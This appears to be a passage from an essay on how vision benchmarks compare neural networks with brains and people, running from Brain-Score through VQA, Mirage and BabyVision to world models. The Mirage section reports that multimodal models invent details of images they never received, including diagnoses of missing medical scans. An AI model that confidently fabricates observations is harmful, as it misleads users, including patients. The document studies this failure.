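Here y is the neuron's response to each picture, X is the activity of one network layer for the same pictures, w is a set of weights and ε is noise. The researchers fitted the weights on some of the pictures, predicted the neuron's responses to the rest, and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual responses. A network's score for a brain area is the median correlation over the area's neurons, for the layer that fits best. Because the recordings are noisy, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.89 for V4 and 0.82 for IT.

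Brain-Score is the average of the V4 score, the IT score and a behavioural score. For the behavioural score, 1,472 people saw pictures for a tenth of a second and chose which of two objects they had seen. The score measures how well a network predicts which choices people found hard, so a network that was always right would not get a perfect score.

| Network | ImageNet top-1 (%) | V4 | IT | Behaviour | Brain-Score |
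|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 47.6 | 0.652 | 0.592 | 0.256 | 0.500 |
| AlexNet | 57.7 | 0.631 | 0.589 | 0.245 | 0.488 |
| VGG-19 | 71.1 | 0.672 | 0.566 | 0.338 | 0.525 |
| DenseNet-169 | 75.9 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.378 | 0.549 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.0 | 0.653 | 0.585 | 0.389 | 0.542 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 0.644 | 0.590 | 0.351 | 0.528 |

Among networks with less than 70% top-1 accuracy, ImageNet accuracy and Brain-Score had a correlation of 0.92. Above 70%, the two were not significantly correlated. PNASNet was the most accurate network in the study but ranked 13th on Brain-Score.

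Even the earlier rise in Brain-Score owed little to better predictions of neural activity. DenseNet-169 scored 0.061 higher than AlexNet, and almost three-quarters of that lead came from the behavioural part of the score. AlexNet predicted activity in IT slightly better than ResNet-101 did, and a small network with under 50% accuracy on ImageNet predicted it as well as PNASNet did.

The levelling-off above 70% is less certain than it looks, because the networks in that range differ by only about 12 points in accuracy, and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. Schrimpf and colleagues also warned that they could not tell whether networks had stopped becoming more brain-like or the recordings were too limited to show further gains.

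### A decline or a plateau

Five years later, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that the fit was getting worse. They first saw this in three sets of IT recordings on the Brain-Score website, where the more accurate of 104 networks tended to predict the neurons' responses less well. The pictures in those experiments were greyscale, and the drop could have come from testing networks on unfamiliar images, so they turned to recordings made with detailed colour photographs like ImageNet's.

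In that experiment, two monkeys each saw 14 photographs while electrodes recorded 63 neurons in one monkey and 32 in the other. The monkey looked at a fixed dot while each photograph appeared in many positions around it (256 for one monkey and 49 for the other), so that each part of the picture in turn fell where the neurons could respond to it. This produced a map of which parts of the photograph made the neurons fire.

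Linsley and colleagues tested 135 networks on these maps. The best fit that any network achieved fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. Vision transformers, networks trained without labels and networks trained on extra data or adversarial examples followed the same pattern. The maps suggested that the fit fell because the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that go with faces, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks often responded to the background.

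These neurons came from areas that respond strongly to faces, and ImageNet has no class for faces or people. With 14 photographs per monkey, a few unusual pictures could also have a large effect. The researchers answered that neurons chosen for their response to objects had shown the same decline in the Brain-Score data.

The networks in this study were mostly ready-made ones that differed in architecture, training data and training method at the same time. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the number of training images. They scored each network on recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT and on behaviour, with 1 as the highest possible score, and fitted a curve to the results:

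behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. Raising it from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations lifts the behavioural score from 0.30 to 0.47, but the neural score only from 0.39 to 0.44. The neural curve levels off at 0.48. The behavioural curve has no such limit, but halving a network's distance from a perfect score would take roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf caution that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested.

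In these experiments, behavioural scores closely tracked ImageNet accuracy, while neural scores levelled off as accuracy rose. The 2023 study found that neural scores declined instead, perhaps because it included larger networks and used different neurons and pictures. Neither study supports the earlier expectation that further gains on ImageNet would produce better models of inferior temporal (IT) cortex.

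A good neural score shows that a network's activity contains information that predicts neurons' responses, but not that the network recognises objects in the way a brain does. The score is based on a weighted sum of the network's activity, which can pick out whatever helps to predict a neuron, whether or not the network uses it to name objects. Gokce and Schrimpf found that ResNets and EfficientNets already had fairly high neural scores before any training, when they could not recognise anything.

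### Agreement beyond chance

Comparing mistakes avoids the need to match units with neurons. Simply counting how often two observers agree is misleading, though, because two accurate observers will agree on most pictures whatever their methods. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this with a measure they call error consistency. If two observers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong is

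c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If c_obs is the share actually observed, error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

This is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement in the social sciences. It is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

Suppose two observers are each right on 90 of 100 pictures. By chance they should agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they agree on 86%, κ is (0.86 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.22. Each observer makes ten errors, and three of these are on the same pictures, compared with one expected by chance.

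The 2020 study applied this to the pictures from the texture experiment, which combine one object's shape with another's surface. The networks tested included CORnet-S, which was designed to resemble the visual cortex and had ranked second on Brain-Score.

| Pair of observers | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
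| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

Despite its high Brain-Score, CORnet-S made nearly the same mistakes as an ordinary ResNet-50 and shared hardly any more with people than would be expected by chance. Across 16 standard networks, higher ImageNet accuracy did not go with more human-like errors on these pictures or on line drawings, but it did on silhouettes. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the more accurate networks agreed less with people, but that result is based on only two people.

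A person and a network can make quite a few of the same errors on ordinary photographs. Karpathy and GoogLeNet both failed on 30 of the 1,500 images in the 2014 test, where chance would give about five, so their κ was 0.30. The two human labellers had a κ of 0.23, though on only 204 images. Wrong labels raise both figures because they make both members of a pair appear to fail on the same image.

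### Seventeen kinds of altered picture

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger comparison. In a darkened laboratory, 90 people completed 85,120 trials on 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, silhouettes, blurred and rotated photographs, and photographs with added noise. As in the texture experiment, they saw each picture only briefly and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers tested 52 models on the same pictures.

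The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most kinds of picture. More training data helped more than a newer architecture. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, beat people by a wide margin overall. The researchers pointed out that people might have done better with longer to look.

More accurate models did not always make more human-like errors. On 12 of the 17 kinds of picture, models had overtaken people in accuracy, but their mistakes still differed greatly from people's, and the more accurate models were no closer. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and the pictures from the texture experiment), people were still more accurate, and error consistency rose almost in step with the models' accuracy. CLIP made the most human-like errors of the models trained on large datasets, but Noisy Student, trained on a similar number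 of images, did poorly on this measure.

Part of this pattern may come from the formula for κ, which can reach 1 only if both observers make the same number of errors. If a person is right on 95% of the pictures and a network on 75%, κ cannot exceed 0.27, even if the network fails on every picture that the person gets wrong. Where people made fewer errors than networks, greater accuracy brought a network closer to the human error rate and so raised the highest κ it could reach, but where networks already made fewer errors, greater accuracy took them further from the human rate.

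Networks mostly agreed with one another. For line drawings, κ was 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have different architectures but were trained on the same images. It was only 0.10 between the ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on ImageNet photographs restyled as paintings. For silhouettes, the two values were much closer, at 0.71 and 0.67. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that networks trained on the same images learn the same shortcuts.

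The choice of test pictures can also create a difference between people and machines. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) re-examines a 2016 experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who recognised it fell by 0.71 on average, while the success rate of machine vision programs fell by 0.14. The researchers concluded that human vision relies on features that the programs lacked, but they had chosen the pictures at the point where people began to fail. When other researchers chose pictures at the point where a network began to fail, the network's success rate fell more than people's did.

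### Training towards human judgements

In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 ImageNet networks with people on which parts of a picture matter and how they use those parts to classify it. More accurate networks resembled people less, and *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the same trade-off in each of three human datasets.

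Their remedy, the neural harmonizer, adds a second goal to training. A game called ClickMe had produced maps of the regions that people find important in about 200,000 ImageNet photographs. For each of these photographs, the harmonizer calculates a similar map for the network from its gradients, which show how strongly each pixel affects the answer. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the loss is

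loss = L + λ Σᵢ ‖Mᵢ − Hᵢ‖

L is the ordinary classification loss. M is the network's map and H is the human map, and they are compared at several levels of detail, indexed by i. The weight λ sets how much the difference between the maps counts. For the other million or so training photographs, only L is used.

Fel and colleagues report that this made networks both more like people and more accurate. The trade-off therefore seems to come from the usual way of training networks, not from a conflict between accuracy and human-like vision. Linsley's group then used the harmonizer on six networks, from VGG-16 to a transformer. In all three recorded areas, the harmonized networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than the best ordinary network. Since the architectures were standard, the mismatch with the brain must lie largely in the training. Even so, the harmonized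 networks explained only 50–60% of the variation in the neurons' activity.

Other researchers train networks to represent pictures as similar when people judge them to be similar. According to Linsley and colleagues, this has helped networks learn from few examples and predict people's judgements. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) continues this work with a new dataset called Levels.

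### When likeness matters

Neuroscientists want a model whose inner workings resemble the brain's, since a program that gets the right answers in a different way explains little about vision. Linsley and colleagues hope that accurate models of IT will reduce the need for animal experiments and help design implants for people with impaired vision. Schrimpf and colleagues presented Brain-Score as a benchmark for brain science and did not claim that a higher score would make a better classifier.

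Whether a network sees as people do also affects what people can conclude from its test score. A person who can identify objects in ordinary photographs can usually recognize a sketch or an overturned chair too, so those cases need not be tested separately. A network that relies on different cues may fail on them, even if it scores as well as a person on the photographs.

Human-like errors may be no advantage in a program with a fixed job and plenty of realistic test pictures. PNASNet did clearly better than people on about 4% of the choices in the behavioural test, which lowered its score for similarity to them. A program that identifies dog breeds would be less useful if it mixed up the same terriers that its users do. When a person checks a program's answers, it also helps if the two make different mistakes, as Karpathy and GoogLeNet mostly did in 2014.

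## From naming objects to understanding a scene: multimodal models

In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, written in October 2012, the year AlexNet won the contest, Karpathy (2012) argued that naming objects is a small part of seeing. He discussed a photograph in which a man weighs himself while President Barack Obama stands behind him and presses a foot on the scale. The caption in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) identifies the man as Obama's trip director, Marvin Nicholson, in a locker room at the University of Texas in 2010.

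Most people get the joke in under a second. Karpathy listed what they have to work out to do so:

- The room has three mirrors, so some of the people in the picture are reflections.
- One man is standing on a scale. The scale covers only a few white pixels, but his posture gives it away.
- Obama's foot is on the scale. This is a fact about positions in the room, not about positions in the flat picture.
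- Pressing on a scale raises the reading.
- The man can't see the foot and probably can't feel it.
- People worry about their weight, so the reading is about to confuse him.
- The onlookers know this and are laughing at what will happen next.
- It is funnier because a president is doing it.

Karpathy thought the people were in a hallway and still understood the joke, so not every detail matters.

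ImageNet has classes for scales and for suits, and a classifier that answered "suit" would have been right about this photograph. Karpathy complained that the field tested its best programs on this kind of labeling. He doubted that more data and better training methods would be enough, and suspected that computers would need bodies and years of experience in the world.

Multimodal models can now explain some visual jokes. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023, it showed the model a picture of a phone with a monitor plug in its charging port. GPT-4 replied that the humour came from connecting a large, outdated plug to a small, modern phone. That answer requires knowing what the objects are for, which ImageNet labels don't record.

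The Obama photograph is no longer a fair test. Karpathy's explanation has been on the web since 2012, and language models learn from web text, so a model could recognise the picture and repeat what people have written about it. A new photograph would avoid this problem, but a model may still work out the answer from the wording of the question.

### The museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued that no list of labels could ever stand for vision in general, even if it responded to Karpathy's complaint by adding actions, moods and relations between people. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, from *Sesame Street*, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. After many rooms of exhibits, he comes to a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

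Raji and colleagues questioned ImageNet's construct validity as a measure of general vision. Any dataset is a finite collection that particular people put together for particular reasons. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog because its organisers wanted to test fine distinctions, and a different group would have chosen other classes. That is harmless if the claim is only about sorting photographs into those classes. But researchers treated ImageNet as a measure of progress in vision as a whole, without a theory of what general vision consists of or why these 1,000 classes would sample it well. Adding classes does not supply that theory. Raji and colleagues recommended testing systems for specific uses and supplementing benchmark scores with other methods, such as audits and targeted tests of behaviour.

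A common reply is that a narrow benchmark can still lead to general methods. For example, Kaiming He's team developed the residual connection to train deeper image classifiers, and it is now a standard part of the networks behind language models. Salaudeen and Hardt's ImageNot experiment also supports this reply, since nine architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet when tested on 1,000 quite different classes.

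The reply is right about methods, but it doesn't answer the objection. Raji and colleagues criticised the inference from a high score to a general ability, and a benchmark can lead to useful inventions even if that inference fails. Their argument also applies to the tests that came after ImageNet, including those meant to cover whole scenes.

### Questions that gave away the answer

Geman, Geman and colleagues (2015) proposed a *Visual Turing Test* that replaced the label with a series of yes-or-no questions about one street scene. A program might have to say whether there is a person in a marked area, then whether that person is carrying something, then whether they are talking to someone else. A computer generated the questions, and a human operator supplied the correct answers and rejected ambiguous questions. The computer chose only questions for which yes and no were about equally likely,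 given the earlier answers, so a program that ignored the picture would get only about half of them right.

Visual question answering, or VQA, became far more popular. Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) showed people a picture and had them write questions that would be hard for a "smart robot". The resulting dataset, *VQA*, had about 760,000 questions on 250,000 pictures, with ten human answers to most questions. If n of the ten people gave the same answer as the program, the program scored

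min(n/3, 1)

so it got full marks for an answer that at least three people had given.

This procedure did not prevent the answers from being predictable. A network that received only the question scored about 50%, which was most of the about 58% it scored when it also received the picture. People scored 83%.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) explained why in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those that began "How many". For questions that began "Do you see a", always answering "yes" was right 87% of the time, because people looking at a picture tend to ask about things in it. ImageNet's workers had been inclined to answer "yes" for a similar reason.

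To fix this, the group found a second picture for each question, similar to the first but with a different answer. If one picture shows a man playing tennis, the other might show a man playing baseball. A program that ignores the pictures gives the same answer to both and gets at least one wrong. This removes the advantage of always saying "tennis", but the method requires a suitable second picture for every question, and most later benchmarks did not use it.

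### Answers without a picture

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, including Fei-Fei Li, tested in *Mirage* whether current models could do the same on newer benchmarks. They first wrote 200 questions about pictures that did not exist, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent these to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without an image and without mentioning that one was missing. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that testers often add, most did so 90–100% of the time. The researchers call such an invented picture a mirage.

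This is dangerous if an upload fails. When the group asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose various missing medical images, it diagnosed an illness, such as a heart attack or melanoma, much more often than it answered "normal" or refused.

The researchers then ran four models on six established benchmarks with and without the images. They define a model's mirage score as

accuracy without images / accuracy with images

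On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy, but this figure includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that is right 75% of the time with the scans and guesses at random without them has a mirage score of 67%, even though it learned nothing from the wording of the questions.

The published counts for three of the benchmarks are enough to correct for guessing. The table shows GPT-5.1's accuracy in per cent. The last column gives the ratio of the two scores after subtracting the guessing rate from each.

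| Benchmark | Guessing | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (30 academic subjects) | 25 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 | 45 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 | 52 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 | 57 |

Without any picture, GPT-5.1 could therefore get about half of its advantage over guessing. That is less than the headline figure but still a serious problem for tests of vision. MMMU-Pro had already excluded questions that text-only models could solve, but newer models can apparently solve many of the rest. Some of this is legitimate, since a medical question may describe symptoms that a doctor would also use.

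GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it scored lower with this warning in 23 subjects and higher in five. Asadi and colleagues infer that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it answers as if it had the picture, but not when it is told to guess. Test designers often look for bad questions by asking a model to guess, so they may miss some. The experiment doesn't identify the patterns, and the model may simply have put in less effort when told to guess.

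The group also trained a small language model, which cannot process images, on some 573,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark called ReXVQA. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, it had been trained on questions written in the same way as those in the test. ImageNet classifiers have the same kind of advantage over people on ImageNet photographs.

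The models do still use the pictures. For a fairer comparison, the researchers took three models and removed every question that any of them had answered correctly without the image, which left only 428 of MMMU-Pro's 1,730 questions. With the images, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of these correctly and Gemini 3 Pro 72.8%. Neither had answered any of them correctly from the text alone, so the pictures must have helped a great deal.

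On MicroVQA, by contrast, GPT-5.1 fell to 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the rate expected from guessing. It seems to have often repeated the wrong answers it had given without the pictures.

The filter is also harsher than it looks, because it removes lucky guesses along with bad questions. If every question on a four-option test required the picture, and three models guessed independently, at least one would still be right on

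1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%

of them. Real models make similar guesses, which lowers this figure, but the removal of 75% of MMMU-Pro does not show that 75% of its questions are flawed.

A model can answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore compares each answer with the one the model gives when the picture is missing, and tests whether the difference is detectable in the model's internal activity.

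### Puzzles from children's books

Benchmarks can also limit the influence of wording by asking about things that are hard to put into words. Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024) built *BLINK* by turning 14 classic computer vision problems into 3,807 multiple-choice questions. In one task, two points are marked on a photograph, and the model has to pick the one closer to the camera. In another, a point is marked on an object, and the model has to find the same point in a second photograph taken from a different angle. Other tasks involve completing a jigsaw or telling a real photograph from a generated one.

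People got 95.7% right. GPT-4V, the best model when the benchmark launched, got 51.3%. Guessing would give 38.1%, so it had covered less than a quarter of the distance between guessing and people. Specialised vision programs did much better on several of the tasks, so the pictures contained enough information for a computer to do those tasks.

In *BabyVision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) went further and took their tasks from textbooks and visual tests for children under 12. They collected similar pictures from the web and discarded those that required reading or cultural knowledge. An annotator wrote out a solution to each question, and two experts had to agree on it. The test has 388 questions of 22 types. About two-thirds have no answer options, so guessing is of little use.

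In one item, three tangled lines lead from a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins, and the model has to match each piece of rubbish to its bin. Gemini 3 Pro described the cup's line ("curves down", "runs along the bottom"), but switched to another line at a crossing and swapped two of the bins. Another item shows a stack of blocks and an arrow, and the model has to choose the view of the stack from the arrow's direction.

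Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test. The table shows their accuracy, in per cent, and that of three models at launch, in January 2026. The models ran at their highest reasoning setting.

| | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 94.1 | 49.7 | 34.4 | 14.2 |
| Following a line through crossings | 100 | 83.3 | 55.6 | 0.0 |
| Choosing the view of a 3D structure | 93.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 19.8 |
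| Continuing a pattern of rotations | 100 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 36.7 |
| Solving a maze | 95.0 | 30.0 | 15.0 | 8.3 |
| Counting stacked blocks | 100 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| Finding two identical figures | 80.0 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 5.9 |

Each type has an average of 18 questions, so the scores for single types are rough, but the overall gap of 44 points is far too large to be due to chance. The models did best where a rule can be stated in words, such as "turn two steps to the left".

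The researchers also gave 20 of the questions to 80 children in four age groups. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points lower than the six-year-olds. The comparison with children is much weaker than the one with adults, because each question is worth five points and all the children came from one school.

Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they translate the picture into words and reason about the words, which loses the exact course of a line or the outline of a gap. The transcripts fit this, but if it were a complete explanation, programs that answer by drawing should do well. On an adapted version of the test, the best image generator solved only 18.3% of the problems and none of the mazes.

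The trouble may begin earlier, in the image encoder. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of pictures that CLIP represents as nearly identical although people see an obvious difference, such as a dog facing left in one and right in the other. Multimodal models that used CLIP as their encoder often failed on questions about these differences. CLIP's training captions rarely mention which way a dog is facing.

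Most of the gap on BabyVision has since closed. NVIDIA lists a developer-reported score of 85.7% for Kimi K3, 8.4 points below the adults and 36 points above the best model in January. Kimi K3 was tested "with Python", meaning that it could write and run programs while solving a problem. A program can enlarge part of a picture, compare two shapes pixel by pixel or search a maze systematically. The score shows that a model with ordinary software tools can now solve most of these problems. It doesn't show how much Kimi K3's own perception has improved, because neither the adults nor the models in January had such tools.

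Some of the rise may come from training on similar questions. The BabyVision questions are public, and Chen's group collected 1,400 similar ones for training. Training a model on mazes and block counts will raise its score on this test, perhaps without much effect on other visual tasks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still could not reliably read a clock face, a task as basic as anything in BabyVision but not among its 22 types.

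### One model, three scores

Multimodal models can describe a whole scene, but they are worse than specialised classifiers at ImageNet classification. Part of the gap comes from how researchers test them. A classifier can only output a class from its list, but a multimodal model can output any text, so researchers have to decide what to ask and how to match the reply to a class.

Kisel and colleagues compared the usual methods. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy against the official labels on 625 photographs, one from each class they studied.

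| What GPT-4o had to do | Guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose among the right class and three random ones | 25% | 99.6% |
| Choose among the right class and three that are easily confused with it | 25% | 90.7% |
| Choose from the full list of 1,000 classes | 0.1% | 74.7% |

Every row uses the same model and photographs. Telling a terrier from a teapot, a lorry and a lemon is easy, so the first row is almost no evidence that the model can recognise terriers. Earlier studies disagreed about whether multimodal models match older image classifiers, and Kisel and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in method like those between the rows.

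Even when given the full list of classes, models sometimes give an answer that isn't on it. LLaVA-OneVision did so for 26.8% of the photographs and GPT-4o for 5.3%. Some studies had counted these answers as errors. The researchers instead used a text encoder to convert each one to the class with the closest meaning, which raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. Its accuracy reached 62.0% when it described the object freely and they converted the description to a class. GPT-4o did better with the list (76.4%) than with free answers (70.9%), so no single method is fair to every model.

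Some of the answers that lose points are reasonable. Qwen3-VL called a suspension bridge the Brooklyn Bridge, which is more specific than the label. It also answered "camera lens" for a picture labelled "lens cap", and GPT-4o answered "seagull" for a bird that annotators had labelled an albatross. ImageNet has no class for lenses or seagulls, so a gull has to be labelled as something else.

The size of the gap also depends on the labels. On the 31,250 validation photographs of the 625 classes, GPT-4o was 13.7 points behind the supervised model EVA-02 under the official labels and 7.7 points behind under the group's corrected ones. On the 1,894 photographs that showed a single class but had the wrong official label, GPT-4o scored 38.3% and EVA-02 26.8%. EVA-02 still beat the newer GPT-5.4 when the same group later relabelled all 1,000 classes.

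The remaining difference probably comes mostly from training. EVA-02 learned the classes from ImageNet's own training photographs, while a multimodal model has to work out from a name such as "tiger cat" which photographs ImageNet's creators put under it. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) found that multimodal models contained the information needed to tell the classes apart, but could not use it to give the right answer without enough training examples. The models were more accurate on classes that had appeared more often in their training data. After training on ImageNet's labels, they were about as accurate as the best classifiers.

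A multimodal model's lower ImageNet score is therefore weak evidence that it recognises less in an image. The lower score is still a good reason to use a specialised classifier to sort a million photographs into a fixed list of categories.

### Li's case for spatial intelligence

Fei-Fei Li now considers naming objects an early step. In her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025), she argues that AI lacks spatial intelligence, the ability to understand where things are, how they relate and what will happen if someone acts on them. People use it to park a car or catch a set of keys, and in her view it came before language and supports much of our thinking. She calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and writes that multimodal models rarely do better than chance at estimating distance, orientation and size.

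Her remedy is a new kind of system called a world model. It would generate geometrically and physically consistent scenes, accept images and actions as well as text, and predict how a scene changes after an action. A video of a car driving through a city only has to look right from the camera's position, but a world model would also have to include the street behind the camera.

Li has a financial interest in this argument, as she is a co-founder and the chief executive of World Labs, a company that develops world models. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, in *李飞飞教机器人摸麻将挤牙膏，AI终于有“手感”了* (2026), describes World Labs' product Marble, which turns text, pictures or video into a three-dimensional scene that people can explore. Marble can also output the solid surfaces of a scene, so a physics program can calculate whether an object would hit a wall. The *Mirage* study, of which Li is a senior author,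 also suits her case, though its results don't depend on her view of what should come next.

BabyVision's launch scores supported her on mazes and block counting. But her remark about chance was already too strong for some spatial tasks, since Gemini 3 Pro chose the right view of a structure two-thirds of the time. Kimi K3's later score suggests a multimodal model with a programming tool can solve many spatial puzzles without the kind of world model she describes.

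Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) defend a rival view in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. (This Li is Yuxuan Li, and another of the researchers, Robert Geirhos, led the texture experiment.) The researchers argue that large-scale training on a simple task is turning video generators into general-purpose vision systems, much as it turned language models into general-purpose text systems. Their evidence comes from Veo 3, Google's video generator. According to Stanford HAI, Veo 3 simulated buoyancy and solved mazes without training on those tasks, in tests that covered more than 18,000 generated videos. If this trend continues, spatial understanding may not need a separate kind of model. Most of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so this side has a commercial interest too. Also, a convincing video of a floating boat does not prove that the program could predict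 how much cargo would sink it.

Robots provide a stricter test, because a hand that is a few centimetres off misses the object. Fei-Fei Li also took part in T-Rex, a 2026 project that gave a robot a sense of touch for tasks such as moving eggs and screwing in light bulbs. 爱范儿 reports an average success rate of 65% over 12 tasks, 30 percentage points higher than the best competing model. Feeding the touch data into an existing model had worked badly, apparently because reacting to a slipping cup has to happen much faster than planning from a picture. This supports Li's claim that acting in the world takes more than describing it. It is less relevant to Karpathy's photograph, because a model can learn from text that a foot on a scale raises the reading, even if it can't learn from text how hard to press without the man noticing.
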